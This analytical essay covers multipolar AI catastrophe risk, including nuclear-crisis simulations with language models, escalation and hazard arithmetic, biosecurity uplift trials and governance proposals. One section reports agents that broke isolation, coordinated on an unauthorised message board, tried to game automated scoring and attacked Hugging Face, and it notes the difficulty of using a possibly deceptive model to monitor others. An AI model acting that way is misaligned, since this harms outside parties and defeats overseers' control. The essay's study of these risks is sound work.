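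### Petrov and Arkhipov

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. He had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, because ground radar showed nothing and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' launch detectors.

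In an earlier near miss, on 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, the air inside was stifling, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might have begun. According to one officer on board, Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, calmed him down. Historians still disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing it.

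Neither man could have destroyed the world alone. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and one torpedo would have started a nuclear war only if leaders on both sides had then made further bad decisions. But both incidents happened while deterrence was working as intended. The superpowers were ready to retaliate within minutes because each feared a surprise attack, and this left very little time to discover a mistake.

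AI could shorten that time further. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could contribute to a war by speeding up a crisis, overwhelming leaders with information and amplifying their blind spots. Turchin and Denkenberger add that people may find it harder to recognise a false alarm when an AI runs the warning system. Petrov knew that his satellites were new and unreliable, and he knew roughly what a real attack should look like. An officer who receives a confident recommendation from a system far more intelligent than he is may have no comparable reason to doubt it.

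### A war at machine speed

Turchin and Denkenberger think two military AIs could coexist peacefully for years and then, within minutes or even milliseconds, begin attacking each other with stronger and stronger cyberweapons. They compare this to the events of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A large automated sale had set off rapid trading between computer programs, each of which reacted to prices that the others were driving down.

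Whether a small incident grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is *k* times as strong as the attack before it, then after *n* responses

*strength of the latest attack = strength of the first × k^n*

Suppose the two AIs respond once a second. If each response is 5 percent weaker than the last attack, the exchange has almost died out after 100 seconds, but if each is 5 percent stronger, the latest attack is about 130 times as strong as the first. This escalation could happen without either AI seeking a large war, since each may only be following a rule to respond slightly harder than it was hit. A human supervisor who takes ten minutes to understand what is happening would intervene far too late.

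The stock market had protections that rival AIs might lack. One exchange automatically paused trading in the most important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Other exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In a multipolar world, no authority could pause all the fighting, and nobody could reverse the deaths. Rivals could agree in advance to build in automatic pauses, but each would worry that another might strike during one.

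A very fast war would probably begin with cyberattacks, which are unlikely to kill everyone. Such a war would be much more dangerous if the AIs also controlled physical weapons. An AI could decide in a fraction of a second to launch a missile or release a pathogen, but the missile would take about half an hour to reach another continent and the pathogen would take weeks to spread. People would have time to see the disaster coming but would be unable to reverse the decision.

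Civilians could also die without being targets. Turchin and Denkenberger expect warring AIs to hide and spread their software across many computers, which would make it hard to attack them without killing people nearby.

### Two military AIs aimed at each other

A war between military AIs could also threaten everyone, even if neither AI was built to kill all humans. Suppose the world consists of two hostile groups, A and B. One AI is built to kill everyone outside A, and the other is built to kill everyone outside B. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the two AIs together could be equivalent to a single AI with the goal of killing all humans.

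The argument is correct that every person is on at least one AI's list, but everyone dies only if both attacks succeed. If the attacks happen at the same time and each independently has a 50 percent chance of killing its whole target group, there is a 25 percent chance that everyone dies, a 50 percent chance that only one group has survivors, and a 25 percent chance that both groups do.

If one side's AI wins quickly by destroying its rival's weapons, the people on its side survive. But if both AIs have second-strike capability, meaning they can retaliate after being attacked, neither can save its own side by winning quickly. Second-strike capability supports deterrence, but if deterrence failed, it would make a war between two opposed AIs most like an attack by one AI on everyone.

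The equivalence is weaker if the AIs also care about protecting their own groups. Each would then defend some of the people the other was trying to kill, and both would have a reason to accept a truce. A single AI that wanted everyone dead would defend nobody and have no such reason to stop. A government is unlikely to deliberately build a weapon that ignores its own citizens' safety, but it might train an AI to destroy enemies without properly teaching it when to stop. Turchin and Denkenberger also warn that an AI might kill everybody if the category of people it has to spare became empty. This could happen, for instance, if it recognised its own side by a radio signal and the transmitter failed.

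The real world also contains people on neither side. An AI built for a war between India and Pakistan would have no reason to target Brazilians. Neutral people would die only if the weapons had effects their users could not contain, such as nuclear winter or the spread of an engineered pathogen. So the argument shows that total destruction can happen without anyone wanting it, but whether a war between two military AIs would go that far depends mostly on their weapons.

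### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in a crisis by having language models play the leaders of nuclear states. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

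The players chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. When a player chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, without telling the opponent that this was an accident.

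At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95 percent of the games. The three models differed in how often they went that far and beyond:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic nuclear threats | Games with all-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
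| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Of the three all-out attacks, Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when the accident rule made GPT-5.2's already extreme choices worse. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. When one side took a nuclear action, its opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2's results support the worry about actors with nothing left to lose. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Sometimes its opponents had predicted that it would continue to hold back, and it attacked instead.

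Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found a similar pattern in a game where retaliation was impossible, so deterrence could not account for any restraint. Each of nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest against a country without nuclear weapons. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing and in none when its side was level or ahead. Four other models recommended a strike every time even when their side was already winning.

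Claude Sonnet 4.6's restraint depended too much on the language it reasoned in to be a reliable basis for safety. When it was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs but in none of the equivalent Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese.

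### How much the simulations show

Payne's rules and scenarios encouraged escalation. A player gained ground by escalating further than its opponent, and a threat to destroy cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction. A model that launches under those instructions may simply be playing the game well.

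League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much more restraint than Payne did, using different rules. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, even after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference.

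The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), also found that models rarely chose nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. On crisis questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers. When asked the same crisis question five times, models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases.

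The 2 percent rate is per answer and Payne's 95 percent is per game, which explains part of the gap between them. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of such games would include it. His rules, his scenarios or the choice of models could explain the rest of the gap.

A more basic objection is that nobody dies in a simulation. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, which suggests they treat a game differently from a real decision. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that Payne himself says his study does not prove that current systems are dangerous. A superintelligence would also differ greatly from these models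 in its training and abilities, so the percentages are almost useless for predicting how often it would attack.

The results are useful despite this objection. Tong Zhao, a security researcher quoted by Jacobs, suggests that AI models may not understand "stakes" as humans do. If that remained true of an AI controlling real weapons, the threat of destruction might not restrain it. The conditions that led to nuclear use in the games are also ordinary. Real crises have deadlines, and a government may well order its AI to settle a dispute on the government's terms. The simulations are therefore a good reason not to assume that a model that shows restraint in one test will show it in a real crisis.

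### Whether more capable systems would be more careful

A superintelligence might be much better than Petrov at recognising a false alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the system reports an attack, the chance that it is real is only about 0.1 percent. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 50 percent, and a third such report raises it to 99.9 percent. An AI could make many such checks in seconds, although they would help much less if the systems shared a flaw or a rival had forged the data.

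An AI might also have more time to decide whether to retaliate. Cold War leaders feared they would have to launch their missiles before incoming ones destroyed them, but an AI with hidden copies could wait to find out whether an attack was real. Its backups would therefore make it less likely to start a war by mistake, even though they also make it harder to deter.

A more intelligent system should also be better at foreseeing that a war would ruin everyone, including itself. This is probably the strongest reason to expect restraint from superintelligences that want to survive. But a system can foresee a danger and still fail to avoid it. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Foresight also does not solve the bargaining problem in which each side expects to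 be worse off if it waits. If an AI or its owner wanted everyone dead, foresight would make the AI more dangerous.

Turchin and Denkenberger give further reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would always use its weapons carefully. Several AIs acting at once would make the world harder to predict, even for them. An AI is also likely to acquire weapons before it becomes superhumanly good at prediction, because it has to protect itself from rivals early on. AIs would therefore have to show restraint during a period when they could already cause enormous destruction but still badly misjudge one another.

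## How the risk grows with the number of actors and the years

The earlier risk formula covered one period and at most one attempt. A multipolar world would have to survive every capable actor, year after year. Its yearly hazard is the average number of successful attempts per year:

*yearly hazard = (actors with the means) × (attempts per actor per year) × (chance that rivals fail to stop an attempt)*

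Accidents count as attempts. If the hazard stays constant and attempts happen independently,

*chance of surviving T years = e^(−hazard × T)*

Suppose ten actors have the means of total destruction, each attempts it once every 1,000 years on average, and rivals stop 90 percent of attempts. The risk of destruction is then 10 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.001 a year, and the world has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century.

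Suppose a million actors have the means, and each makes one attempt per million years. Each actor attempts destruction 1,000 times less often than those in the ten-actor world, but together they average one attempt a year. If rivals still stop 90 percent of attempts, the hazard is 0.1 a year, and the chance of surviving a century is about 0.005 percent. For the chance of survival to return to 90 percent, rivals would have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts.

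These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. An average of one attempt per actor per million years could come from a million actors who are each slightly dangerous, or from 999,999 who would never attack and one who attacks every year. This is why the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves, matters so much once many people have the means.

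### More actors also mean more defenders

Altman and Zuckerberg could object that extra actors would help to stop attacks. Suppose each actor makes one attempt per 1,000 years, and each of the others independently has a 20 percent chance of stopping it. The middle column of the table gives the chance of surviving a century under these assumptions. The last column also assumes that 5 percent of attempts use a method nobody can stop.

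| Actors | Survival if rivals have a chance against every attempt | Survival if nobody can stop 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 85% |
| 5 | 81% | 80% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% |
| 20 | 97% | 88% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 61% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.7% |

If each rival has some chance of stopping any attempt, a world with many actors becomes very safe, because the chance that every rival fails shrinks exponentially with the number of actors, while the number of attempts grows only in proportion to it. But if 5 percent of attempts are unstoppable, 1,000 actors making 100 attempts per century would produce an average of five unstoppable attacks per century, however many defenders there are. The real share could be much higher than 5 percent, because an intelligent attacker that knew of an unstoppable method would choose it.

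Defenders can also learn from failed attacks, although attackers can too. In the million-actor world, somebody makes an attempt about once a year, and on average nine attempts fail before one succeeds. If defenders learned enough to halve the hazard every five years, the world would have about a 49 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. In the ten-actor world, somebody makes an attempt only about once a century, so defenders have little to learn from. Without any improvement, that world has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years.

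### The unilateralist's curse

Adding actors can cause a disaster even if all of them want to avoid one. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one way this can happen, which they called the "unilateralist's curse". Several well-meaning actors separately estimate whether an action affecting everyone would do more good than harm, and some are too optimistic. If any actor can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one determines whether the action is taken.

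Suppose several superintelligences are considering whether to release a new microbe to clean up pollution, and the microbe would in fact destroy the world's crops. Each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the microbe is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 23 percent with five superintelligences, 64 percent with 20, and above 99 percent with 100.

The actors could agree that a project may go ahead only if most of them think it is safe. With five superintelligences, the chance that at least three make the same mistake is about 0.1 percent, assuming they make mistakes independently. But rivals would have to tell one another about their secret projects, and a majority could wrongly block something useful, such as a vaccine.

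The curse applies to defence as well. If four rivals are watching a harmless laboratory, and each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking it for a weapons project and bombing it, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of them will. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, raise a similar worry that, among people who want to stop AI, those who least believe it can be made safe may take the most drastic action. They mention Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the "Unabomber", who claimed in a book he wrote in prison that people could prevent human extinction only by organising a smaller catastrophe.

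### Rivals that fail together

The calculations so far mostly treat actors as independent, but AI systems may share flaws or cooperate. OpenAI's agents did both when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI systems, investigated the incident with a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, to test their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

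If each of the 1,200 had decided independently, with a 1 percent chance of joining, only about 12 would have joined. But many of them were in the same situation. OpenAI had accidentally given them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automated scoring. They also shared information and assigned work to one another. Some took risks with their own tasks to help the group.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records because there was far too much material for three people. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Rival superintelligences that used similar models to watch one another would have the same problem.

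All these agents came from one developer and were taking the same test. Systems from competing companies would have more varied training and perhaps opposed goals, so they might report an attack or refuse to join it. The 700 attackers were also a small share of all the agents OpenAI launched, though most of the others never used the message board, so they may never have had the chance to join. The incident is good evidence that 1,200 agents are not 1,200 independent safeguards, but much weaker evidence that rival companies' AIs would collude.

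Shared flaws can make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how often AIs can stop each other's attacks. Suppose there are 100 AIs, each with a 1 percent chance of being hostile enough to attempt total destruction. If they are all copies of one model, there is a 1 percent chance that all are hostile, with nobody left to oppose them. If they are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is hostile, but most of the others can try to stop it. The independent AIs are safer only if they stop more than about 99 percent of attacks. Zuckerberg's proposal for several laboratories whose models hold different values would therefore help against attacks that rivals can stop, but it could greatly increase the danger from an attack they can't stop.

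### How many people could gain the means

Few people who want to commit mass murder have the skills to make a biological weapon. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, points out that most people do not want to be terrorists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could give those skills to the many people who do. If they had an easy way to kill millions, he wrote, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

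Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen if they could. If 10,000 experts have the necessary skills, the chance that any of them would do it is about 1 in 1,000. If AI gave the same ability to 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, about eight of them would do it. This assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to do it.

Knowing how to build a weapon may not be enough to build one. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to explain it fully. After reading the interview, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design himself. He could not have built the bomb without plutonium, which governments control. Biological weapons require fewer scarce materials, so the risk from them depends heavily on how hard the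 laboratory work is.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All had a well-equipped laboratory and the internet, but the researchers gave only half access to leading AI models.

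Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people got through with AI than without it. A later analysis of the same data estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit.

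The result surprised most of the 77 forecasters and experts surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Their median prediction was that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed.

A later analysis suggests that the trial may understate what newer models can do. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose and join pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had given wrong advice that models from 2026 no longer give, so poor laboratory skills explain less of the failure than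 they first seemed to. However, the analysis used old data, and only another trial can show whether better advice would have led to more success.

AI has helped novices much more with computer work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

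Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has found that AI also helps with laboratory work. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and some novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with its help. But their success does not show how many would have managed without AI.

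The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a trial in which novices spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's model or a competitor's, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help, but the trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work.

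It may also be more useful to study experts than novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will help experts first, and that this matters more for existential risk than helping novices. An expert already has the practical skills and perhaps a laboratory, so good advice could help them more. But there are far fewer experts than novices, which limits how many capable actors this could add.

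Parry and her colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent before respondents knew the trial's result and 0.2 percent afterwards. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7 percent. If the yearly risk stays the same, 0.2 percent a year adds up to about 18 percent over a century, and 0.7 percent to about 50 percent.

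Such an outbreak would be terrible, but far short of human extinction. Making a known virus is much easier than designing one that could kill everyone, which no expert knows how to do. A superintelligence might both supply the design and do the laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory project OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. Once an AI can carry out such a project with real equipment, the user's skill hardly matters. The number of capable actors would then depend on how many people control such systems and how many systems nobody controls.

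### Limiting who holds the means

**Nonproliferation.** In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, only nine have them. This is the best evidence that governments can limit the number of actors with a dangerous technology. But nuclear weapons need rare materials, and governments still failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building them.

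The closest equivalent for AI may be the factories that make computer chips. Turchin and Denkenberger counted about 200 of them, but thought that even closing them all might not prevent dangerous AI, because enough computers to build it probably exist already. The limit would also have to tighten over time. If the cost of training a dangerous system halved every year, one that cost $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in ten years. Nobody could recall a dangerous model once people had downloaded it.

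Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites would need to act much faster and with more force than that agency does, which would make it in effect a world government for AI. They expect it to get little support unless a spectacular accident happens first. Nonproliferation would also leave a few governments or companies with enormous power over everyone else, and they could withhold AI's benefits, such as new medicines, from countries that displeased them.

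**Preventive policing.** Bostrom proposes that states watch people closely enough to make it almost impossible for any individual or small group to carry out a forbidden act. In an extreme version, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would check the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. Even if the AI wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, officers would have to investigate about 8,000 innocent people a day worldwide. A government could also use the system to find its critics, and the system would not restrain a government that wanted to build a weapon capable of total destruction itself.

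Bostrom also wants a reliable way to settle disputes between states when their security is at stake. This could prevent arms races and stop a government from secretly building a weapon of total destruction. But states would have to give up their veto over the decisions they care about most, and people who disliked the result would have no other country to escape to.

Superintelligences might keep promises that governments would break. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes one future in which AIs enforce a treaty and everyone can verify that the AIs obey it. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly discuss a network of AIs that would police one another. But AIs able to make binding agreements could also make one against humans. People might also not understand the treaty's terms, and if the AIs could never change the treaty, nobody could correct a mistake in it.

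Governments could instead leave the number of actors alone and try to improve defences, as Buterin proposes. Nielsen points out that markets underinvest in protection because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax. Improving defences would concentrate less power than the other proposals, but it would not help against a method of destruction that no defence can stop.

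### Would one superintelligence be safer?

The hazard formula gives a simple comparison between unipolar and multipolar worlds. Suppose a single ruler, human or AI, would attempt total destruction or cause it by accident once per 1,000 years on average. Nobody could stop it, so the hazard is 1 × 0.001 × 1, or 0.001 a year. This is the same as in the world of ten actors whose rivals stop 90 percent of attempts. If every actor is equally dangerous, a world of *N* actors is safer than a unipolar one only if

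*share of attempts that rivals stop > 1 − 1/N*

With ten actors, rivals have to stop more than 90 percent of attempts; with 100, more than 99 percent; and with a million, more than 99.9999 percent.

In reality, a single ruler would not be equally dangerous. With no rivals, it would have no reason to rush a dangerous experiment or strike first, but it would also not have to fear retaliation. As Altman warned, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. The formula also leaves out tyranny. A permanent dictatorship might not count as total destruction, but many people would consider it almost as bad.

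How much risk of tyranny people should accept depends on how many actors have the means of destruction. Suppose a world police force cuts the risk of destruction to 0.01 percent a year, but each year there is a 0.2 percent chance that its leaders establish a permanent dictatorship. Over a century, the risk of destruction is about 1 percent and the risk of dictatorship about 18 percent. Many people would reasonably reject such a police force in the ten-actor world, where the risk of destruction without it is only 10 percent, but rejecting it would be hard to defend in the million-actor world, where destruction is otherwise nearly certain.

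Trying to create a unipolar world would itself be dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that planning to take over the world with the first superintelligence gives people a reason to turn AI into a weapon. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* predicts that a country attempting this would work in secret and neglect safety in its hurry. Its author estimates that such an attempt would avoid existential catastrophe a quarter of the time, compared with three-quarters for an attempt at a multipolar outcome.

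These estimates are one person's guesses, and they do not support the idea that armed rivals would keep one another in check. The essay calls an outcome multipolar if no nation can dominate the others. Its examples include the AI-enforced treaty and a project in which all the nuclear powers build one superintelligence together. Bostrom would call either arrangement a singleton if the shared authority could overrule every member. The estimates therefore favour shared control over control by one nation, but they do not favour several independent superintelligences over one.

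A world policed tightly enough to prevent total destruction could still be multipolar in most respects. The American states compete for businesses and write most of their own criminal laws, but they are not allowed to go to war with one another. Rival superintelligences could pursue different goals and compete for resources under an authority that only prevented weapons of total destruction, but the world would be unipolar on that one matter. If the superintelligences could defy the authority or leave it, the world would be more multipolar, but the authority could no longer reliably prevent an attack.

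To make tyranny less likely, the members could share control of the authority. If it needed approval from three of five powers before using force, no single power could turn it against the others. But three powers acting together could turn it against the other two, and a fast attack might be over before the members had voted.
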